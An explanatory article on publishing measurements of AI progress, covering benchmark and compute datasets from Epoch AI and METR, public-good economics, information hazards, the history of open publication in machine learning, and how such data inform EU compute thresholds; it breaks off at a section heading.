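# Publishing Measurements of AI Progress: Open Data as a Public Good, and When to Withhold for Safety

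## What AI progress data are, and what public goods and information hazards are

AI progress data are datasets and results that show how capable AI systems are, what went into them, and how fast both change. Research institutes, universities, government bodies and the companies that build the systems produce these data, and outsiders rely on them for much of what they know about the pace of AI development. Many producers publish their data for free, although machine-learning research as a whole has become less open. The usual economic argument for publishing the data is that they are a public good. The main argument for withholding some of them comes from the study of information hazards, which are risks that true information can create.

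### The main kinds of measurement data

Some of the data describe inputs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, maintains a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems built since 1950. It records each system's cost, hardware and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Companion datasets cover chip sales and data centres, which the institute tracks through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Intervals like this matter because some underlying entries, such as the amount of compute each leading company uses, are also estimates.

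A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare what AI systems can do. Epoch AI collects results from more than 40 benchmarks and combines scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is less clear how well such a number predicts usefulness at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two models at the top of its index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

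Another approach measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, hires skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The model's "50 percent time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

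*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The warning still appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

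Annual surveys gather figures from many producers in one place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has chapters on technical performance, the economy, medicine, education and public opinion, among other subjects. Covering so many subjects makes the figures somewhat less current. The ratings in the technical performance chapter, for example, date from March 2026, and Stanford HAI notes in the same chapter that tests meant to stay hard for years now lose their usefulness within months.

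Governments also run evaluations, which are tests or experiments that measure what an AI system can do or tends to do. The best-known government evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release, and publishes some of its results.

Finally, developers hold internal figures that nobody else can collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Developers keep most of that evidence private, but in late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity from GPT-3.5 onward. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed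 sample of company code that it had kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the value fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76.

Internal figures need more caution than the others because outsiders can rarely repeat the measurement. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

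### Measurement data as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Street lighting is the textbook example.

Publishing measurement data turns them into a public good. Data are non-rival by nature, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, which leaves METR with no less to offer anyone else. Whether data are also non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be kept from using them, depends on a decision by whoever holds them. Many companies keep datasets behind a password and sell access. Epoch AI instead releases its data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and reuse them with credit, after which it has no practical way of shutting anyone out.

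Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. For example, suppose a dataset costs $1 million to build and 100 organisations would each get $30,000 of value from it. The total value is $3 million, so building it would leave the group $2 million better off, but no single organisation would spend $1 million on something worth $30,000 to it.

The organisations could split the cost equally, at $10,000 each, which is a third of what each stands to gain. But any one of them could refuse to pay, expect the other 99 to cover its share at about $101 extra apiece, and still use the published data. Economists call this free-riding. If enough of the 100 reason this way, the dataset is never made, although every one of them would have been better off with it.

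Selling access deals with free-riding but excludes anyone who values the data at less than the price. If the producer charges $10,000 and all 100 organisations buy, it recovers its costs. But a student or small newsroom for whom the data are worth $500 goes without, even though one more download costs almost nothing. The producer must also guess in advance who its customers are, which is hard for data on AI progress. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, observes that publishing brings in audiences the staff would not have thought of.

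Epoch AI's own solution is a data service that Sevilla describes as both a public good and a paid service. A client that commissions work may receive a short private report on its strategic question, while Epoch AI releases the data it collected along the way to everyone. The private advice is excludable, so Epoch AI can charge for it and use the profits to help fund the public data.

### Who pays, and what they may want

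Fees do not cover all the costs, and philanthropy supplies most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's listed grants since 2022 total about $47.8 million, or some 96 percent of the money from all donations with a stated amount. A donor that cares about benefits to the public can do what the 100 organisations in the example could not, but the producer then depends heavily on one donor's judgement of what is worth measuring. Some grants carry a specific purpose. Coefficient Giving paid $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and Sentinel Bio paid for the tracking of AI models in biology. Such funding affects which data exist, though it is no sign that the results are slanted.

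Governments also pay for measurements, usually to inform a decision. METR receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. A government may want results on its own timetable and may want them kept confidential. Epoch AI aims to publish what it produces for partners but makes exceptions for governments on sensitive topics.

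Among those who pay for measurements, AI developers have the most at stake in a particular result. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and in June 2025 it was the only AI company with access to them. Sevilla conceded that this had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores on the test. He also called it a mistake to have disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked, and promised that Epoch AI would name the funders of future benchmarks from the start. Epoch AI also holds part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, a financial interest it discloses.

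METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from these companies. This is a weaker tie than a salary or a grant, though METR's work would be much harder without it.

### Information hazards

The argument for sharing these data as a public good assumes that each additional reader does no harm. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), examines cases in which that assumption fails. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition therefore excludes misinformation. The paper catalogues such hazards but expressly leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with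 the benefits of information. Classifying a result as an information hazard therefore raises the question of whether to publish it, but is not enough to decide the matter.

Bostrom's catalogue is long, but three of his types matter most for measurement data. A school examination offers a harmless illustration of each.

A **data hazard** lies in specific details. A pupil who gets hold of the answer key needs nothing more.

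An **idea hazard** is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details. For example, a pupil who hears that the teacher reuses old questions can easily work out how to take advantage of this. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can by itself make others more likely to attempt it and to succeed.

An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already available. For example, old examination papers may sit unread in a school library for years until a notice forbidding pupils to consult them makes pupils aware of them. Bostrom explains that a person who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and that anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression backfire, because concealment suggests that the hidden information is valuable.

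Publishing an AI evaluation can create three kinds of information hazard. The log of a test in which a model broke into a computer may contain working instructions, which is a data hazard. Even without the log, reporting that the model succeeded reveals that such a break-in is possible. A ranking of public models by their skill at break-ins creates no new ability, but it shows a would-be attacker which model to try.

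Bostrom's definition does not specify who suffers the harm. He remarks that for a criminal, the police learning his whereabouts is an information hazard. He also counts the risk that a firm's competitor will learn something useful, even when the competitor intends no harm. A developer that calls a figure hazardous may therefore mean that it would help someone attack the public, speed up AI development everywhere, or help a rival's business. Outsiders might share the first two concerns, but the third is an ordinary commercial interest. It can be hard to tell apart from the second, because the same figure may both speed up AI development and help a rival.

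### Four kinds of release

Disputes over openness in AI often run together four different acts. They put different things into the reader's hands.

| What someone releases | Example | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | METR's time horizons | Judge how capable systems are and how fast they improve |
| The method behind a capability | A training technique that made a model better | Build a similar capability |
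| The test itself | The problems in FrontierMath | Check the questions, run them on another model, or train a model on them |
| A model's weights | The learned numbers that make up an "open-weight" model | Run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards |

The public-good argument fits measurements better than tests, because one user can spoil a test for the rest. If a developer trains a model on the test questions, the model's later scores are inflated, a problem known as contamination, and the test becomes less useful to everyone who relies on it. Some producers therefore keep a held-out test set, which is a set of questions they do not publish. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code but keeps some of its tasks private, and it runs open models only through hosts that agree to retain no data.

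A measurement of AI progress can be published without revealing what is driving that progress, as happened in November 2026. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the central measurement, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the increase. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said these details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He accepted that the redactions make METR's work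 harder to check.

Measurements of AI progress can rarely be separated completely from information about how to speed it up. METR stated publicly that most of the acceleration in AI progress by October 2026 was due to AI itself, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator would want to know both findings, but they also give a competitor some idea of where to look for improvements. Benchmark scores raise a similar problem because they depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Readers who want to check a score need to know how the testers obtained it, but that description may also show others how to get better performance.

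The case for open measurement data therefore concerns measurements and tests, and extends to methods only where publishing a measurement would reveal one. Whether developers should release model weights is a separate dispute, because releasing weights gives people the capability itself. A person can favour publishing every benchmark score while opposing the release of any frontier model's weights, or the reverse.

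## Open publication in machine learning: the default and its retreat

Machine-learning researchers made free publication normal over about two decades. They moved their papers out of subscription journals, posted drafts before peer review, and came to expect code and data alongside results. In 2018 some began to ask whether certain findings were too dangerous to publish immediately. By 2023 OpenAI was withholding basic facts about how it had built its best model, citing competition as well as safety.

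### Free papers

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter explaining why in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The journal charged institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120 for full access. The signatories accepted that commercial publishing had served the field well when papers were hard to distribute. But they argued that now the internet had made distribution cheap, the fees mainly shut out researchers who could not pay, and none of the money reached the authors. They asked colleagues to submit their work to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which had opened in spring 2000. It was free to read online, and authors kept their copyright.

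The old journal was less closed than the letter suggests. Its executive editor replied in *Machine Learning journal* (Holte, 2001) that the publisher put every accepted paper online for free until it appeared in print, and that authors could post copies on their own websites at any time. He said the main changes had been made in the previous 12 months. The free journal had already opened by then, so competition from it may have helped cause them.

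Even with free journals, authors had to wait for publication. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which typically accept between 10 and 30 percent of submissions, and after a rejection they may wait months for the next deadline. They can avoid this delay by releasing a preprint, a version of the paper made public before a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. They usually post preprints on arXiv, a free online repository.

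Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for papers from 63 selective computer-science conferences and found 1 percent of the papers from 2007 and 23 percent of those from 2017. In machine learning, the share had passed 60 percent by then. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, 48 percent of the 2017 papers had gone online before the reviewers reached a decision. These figures are probably too low, because Sutton and Gong counted only exact title matches and left out personal websites and other repositories.

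Preprints let researchers in small groups and poorer countries read the newest work at the same time as everyone else, and share their own. They also sped up the exchange of ideas so much that a follow-up sometimes appeared at the same conference as the paper it built on. But they weakened anonymous review, since reviewers who receive arXiv alerts may learn who wrote the papers they are reviewing.

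In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich organised a petition to defend free access to research after the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) excerpts a report in *Science* that about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had signed by 15 May. The petition also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors.

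The journal's editors replied that they respected the position but thought the journal could co-exist with free outlets by connecting different fields and running a rigorous review process, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018). The journal launched in January 2019 and now lets authors pay to make a paper free to read, which the petition had also opposed.

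### Shared code, data and tests

A free paper lets people read about a result, but they need the code and data to reproduce it. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho attributes much of the recent progress in AI to three open practices that matured together: researchers share datasets that anyone can download, share code that others can rerun exactly, and hold public challenges where competitors work on the same data and are ranked on a leaderboard by an agreed score. Where all three are routine, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one part and share the result.

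Donoho even claims that deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, was replaceable. It won attention through a public image-recognition challenge in 2012, and he thinks another winner would have attracted the same investment and improved in much the same way. That is hard to test because, as he acknowledges, companies spent billions of dollars on staff and computing over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate what the open practices contributed. If he is right, a public leaderboard contributes to progress as well as recording it.

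Sharing was less consistent in practice. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5 percent. The rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that many papers left out something readers needed to replicate the results.

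NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, tried to close that gap in 2019. It expected but did not require authors to submit code with accepted papers, and it made them complete a checklist about their methods, data and statistics. It also invited outsiders to reproduce accepted papers, and volunteers from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 of them.

The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50 percent in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019. Part of the rise may reflect a wider trend, since ICML reached 67 percent that year by encouraging authors to submit code. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they had looked at it in 2,255, and that it had helped them judge the paper in 1,315. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The answers did expose a weakness in how the field reports measurements, because authors considered error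 bars not applicable in 36 percent of submissions. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

Companies had reservations even then. Objections to the code policy included confidential data, proprietary software and experiments too large for anyone else to repeat. Industry authors often submitted papers without code and supplied it after acceptance. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always published fully runnable systems, often for practical and commercial reasons. Publishing papers and results had always been a stronger norm than releasing everything needed to rebuild a system.

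### The first case for delay

The retreat began with a question about safety. In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, nonprofits and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. They asked whether researchers should "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings for security reasons, and pointed to computer security, where people who discover a serious flaw customarily give the developers time to fix it before describing it in public. They noted that AI researchers who withheld results at that time usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example to avoid being beaten to a future result.

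The authors listed options for study rather than recommending a particular policy. The options included assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and letting customers use a model through a central service without access to its inner workings. The authors also doubted that restricting code could stop determined attackers, who might steal it.

OpenAI tried a version of delay a year later. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), dated 14 February, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI declined to release the trained model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead.

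In May the company changed course, as MIT Technology Review reported, and adopted what it called a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. It gave four research groups early access to study how extremists might use the model, whether people would believe its text, how biased it was and how well software could detect its output. OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff found no direct misuse there and only a few explicit plans for it. They did see people discussing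 misuse, most of whom showed little technical understanding, and attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard.

These findings supported releasing the full GPT-2 model, but they cannot show that the delay prevented any harm. The model might have been harmless even if OpenAI had released it in February. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that monitoring forums misses the most capable attackers, such as governments.

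The delay also did not stop others from building similar models. Students at Brown University built one and published it, partly to show that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 too, but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. By November, OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

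The decision divided researchers. EFF, a digital-rights group that helped produce the 2018 report, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to generate hype. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the company on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

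Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such disagreements to underlying beliefs about how much damage misuse would do, whether restricting publication would concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories, whether delay works when another group may release the same thing anyway, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects those systems soon may support delaying a fairly harmless model to build habits and procedures for later ones. On that view, OpenAI's decision is not undermined by there being little known misuse of GPT-2.

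Other developers adopted parts of the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Salesforce published an analysis of social risks alongside its model. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's likely impact on society, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. But a staged release works only if the parts not yet released stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

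### What researchers said in 2019

In September and October 2019, before the last version of GPT-2 was released, a team of social scientists surveyed machine-learning researchers about such restrictions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey.

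About 59 percent of all respondents agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. The question defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious and well-informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. A researcher could therefore support review without wanting anyone to have the power to block a paper.

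Support for openness depended on what was being shared. While 84 percent of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents favoured encouraging researchers to share code and training data over requiring it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry. Each person saw only three of the seven items, so each percentage is based on fewer than half of the respondents.

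The results reflect opinion three years before the release of ChatGPT, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. Still, the results show that many researchers saw no conflict between open science and some caution about publishing. The survey team did not release individual answers because the profession was so small that readers might have worked out who gave them.

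### Competition becomes a stated reason

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, broke more sharply with the old norm. It gave the model's scores on many benchmarks and professional examinations but omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, training data and training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models grew stronger.

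OpenAI held back the GPT-2 model itself but published its size and a description of how it worked. For GPT-4, it withheld those details too. People who measure AI progress could see GPT-4's scores but not what had gone into it, so they had to estimate its training compute.

Google had been one of the most open companies. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which GPT models are built. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for staff to publish and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper relied on current and former researchers, who said the aim was to keep a competitive edge. One said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

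In the same article, a single anonymous source alleged that DeepMind had stopped the publication of research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. If this is accurate, the company withheld a measurement because it was embarrassing, which is a different commercial reason from protecting a technique.

### Telling the reasons apart

The table sorts the main decisions by the reason that the developer, or its staff, gave.

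| Decision | Reason given | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the larger GPT-2 models (2019) | Hazard | Published results of its monitoring, and full release after nine months |
| OpenAI omits GPT-4's training details (2023) | Both | Sutskever's remark that competition mattered more at the time |
| Google DeepMind delays some papers (2025) | Competition | Anonymous accounts from staff |
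| Anthropic redacts what is driving its acceleration (2026) | Both | An assessment by METR, which had examined internal data |

A developer's stated reason for withholding research is weak evidence of its motive, because safety and commercial interest usually both favor withholding. A training method that makes a model better at programming could help a rival sell a coding assistant and help a criminal write malware. A developer that cared only about its rivals could easily cite safety, and one that was sincerely worried about misuse would still gain a commercial advantage by keeping the method secret. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues warned against using misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competitiveness, and asked anyone who adopted new restrictions to explain them publicly.

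The kind of information a developer withholds can hint at its reasons. Knowing the total compute used to train GPT-4 would barely help a criminal abuse it, so preventing misuse is a poor explanation for withholding that number. Concern about accelerating AI development is a better explanation, because other developers could use the number to estimate how much they needed to spend. But those developers are also OpenAI's competitors, so the motive may also be commercial.

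Timing can also help show why a lab withheld its work. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after finding little sign of misuse, as one would expect if hazard was the real concern. OpenAI also had no product based on the model to protect. DeepMind's six-month delay would be much harder to interpret without the accounts from staff, because it gives defenders time to prepare but also gives Google's products a head start.

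### How much developers disclose now

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their models and business practices. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people used their models after release.

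The fall overstates how much any one company changed, because the researchers added new questions in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, the average company answered most of the questions poorly or not at all. OpenAI went against this pattern when it published its pretraining record in late 2026, and new laws that require some disclosure also go against it.

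The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats secrecy as one of several causes of missing evidence. It notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. More disclosure would help with secrecy but would not by itself close the evaluation gap, because developers also lack good enough tests.

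Training hardware is a useful test case because naming the chips reveals much less than describing a training method. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, where many developers share open-weight models. An automated system searched each model's description, code and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training. It found none for more than 40 percent of the models.

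That is a large gap, though most of the models did leave some trace. The method can overcount disclosures because it accepts indirect signs, such as a mention of Nvidia's programming software, without a clear statement by the developer. It can also miss real disclosures, some of which appear only in Chinese-language announcements.

Closed models seem to be no better documented. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38 percent of the closed models it considers notable, and they expect that developers themselves reported it for even fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly acknowledged or reported links to several chip suppliers, but neither reveals which chips trained which model.

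Developers and hosting companies also say little about the hardware and software that run a trained model, which can affect its measured ability. Ríos and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which the open-weight model GLM-4.6 correctly answered between roughly 0 and 85 percent of a set of difficult science questions, depending on which company hosted it. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it reflects the model or how it was run.

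## What public measurements are used for, and who gains from them

Advocates of publishing measurement data argue that it can support government regulation and safety rules, help outsiders check what developers report, and show forecasters whether they were right. They also argue that publication tells the public things that only people inside the companies knew. The evidence for some of these uses is much stronger than for others.

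### Setting legal thresholds

The best-documented use is in European law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document each model and publish a summary of its training content, among other duties. The Act's definition does not give companies a simple way to tell whether a model counts, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

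The Commission drew that number from eight existing models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. For six of them, it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), and then by six, because learning from one token takes about six operations per parameter. For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens works out to about 7.5 × 10²² operations. For the other two, the Commission based its estimates on the chips and hours listed in their model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside a model. The eight estimates range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

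The choice of examples raised the threshold tenfold. The draft had proposed 10²² operations, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European Commission explains in a footnote that it dropped several models from its earlier list because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. A language model trained with 3 × 10²² operations would have met the draft criterion but falls below the final one, so small developers gained most from the change. The Commission did not name the eight models, but it printed enough detail for readers to repeat each calculation.

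The Act itself sets a much higher threshold for the heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) used Epoch AI's data to project how many models would pass 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on a manageable number of the most advanced models. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, was a co-author.

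The Joint Research Centre (2025) later stated that its experts' work had informed the guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. The higher threshold was still 10²⁵ when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described it in April 2026. So public data have changed the lower threshold, but so far they have affected only the debate about the higher one. A range from 25 to 2,007 is also too wide to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, though more disclosure would probably narrow it.

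### Checking what developers report

A compute threshold works only if the compute is counted correctly, and the developer usually does the counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all three rely on self-reported figures.

Outsiders can check such a figure by calculating it in two ways, if they have enough information. One method multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The other uses parameters and tokens, as the Commission did. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found similar results. The simple parameter formula also gives results close to those of more elaborate versions. For Meta's Llama 3.1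 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6 percent below a calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. Nobody outside OpenAI could make these calculations for GPT-4 from official figures.

Erben and colleagues recommended that regulators require both estimates, so that a large gap between them would expose an error or a false report. The Commission instead lets providers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 percent.

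Public benchmark scores could help regulators find training runs that nobody reported. More training compute generally leads to better scores, so Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Such a result could only raise a suspicion, because a more efficient training method or test questions in the training data would produce the same pattern.

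Outsiders can also use public measurements to check the methods behind them. METR calculates time horizons by assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so every tenfold increase in the horizon counts as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters to anyone extending METR's trend line into the future, because a model's horizon can grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model becoming much more capable.

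### Scoring forecasts

Governments plan around forecasts of AI progress, and public data help them judge which forecasts to trust. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. It cautions that not all of these models would fall under the AI Act, but anyone with a good public count will be able to check the forecast. The dates in Erben and colleagues' projection have already passed, so the Commission could compare that projection with the number of models companies have notified it of.

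A forecast is harder to score when it predicts more than a count. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI soon taking over AI research and surpassing human intelligence. In autumn 2026, two commentators compared it with new data and reached opposite conclusions. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from METR's findings at Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted.

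METR's central figure describes how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising, while Naam looked at the length of real tasks at another company. Benchmark scores can accelerate while performance on messy everyday work lags behind. Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released the same detail. The public data therefore don't settle the dispute, but they do show that figures on real tasks from Anthropic would help.

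### Learning what insiders knew

METR's Anthropic assessment also shows how much outsiders can miss when they see only released products. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, so they are much weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

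thezvi points out that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out an explanation that fit the public ones, namely that the company made one unusual jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. thezvi also notes that the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 when the unreleased models are included.

The report also let readers compare Anthropic's position with the company's own safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the two documents together and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Advocates of openness hope for this kind of check when they propose tying precautions to measured capability. A company states in advance which result would require action, someone publishes the result, and readers can see whether the action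 is due. The company may still disagree with their reading, but a crossed threshold is harder to ignore once the result is public.

The EU's rules work in a similar way but use training compute, an input, to stand in for capability. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding which models count as general-purpose. It could do so only if they were good enough to support a legal decision.

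### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

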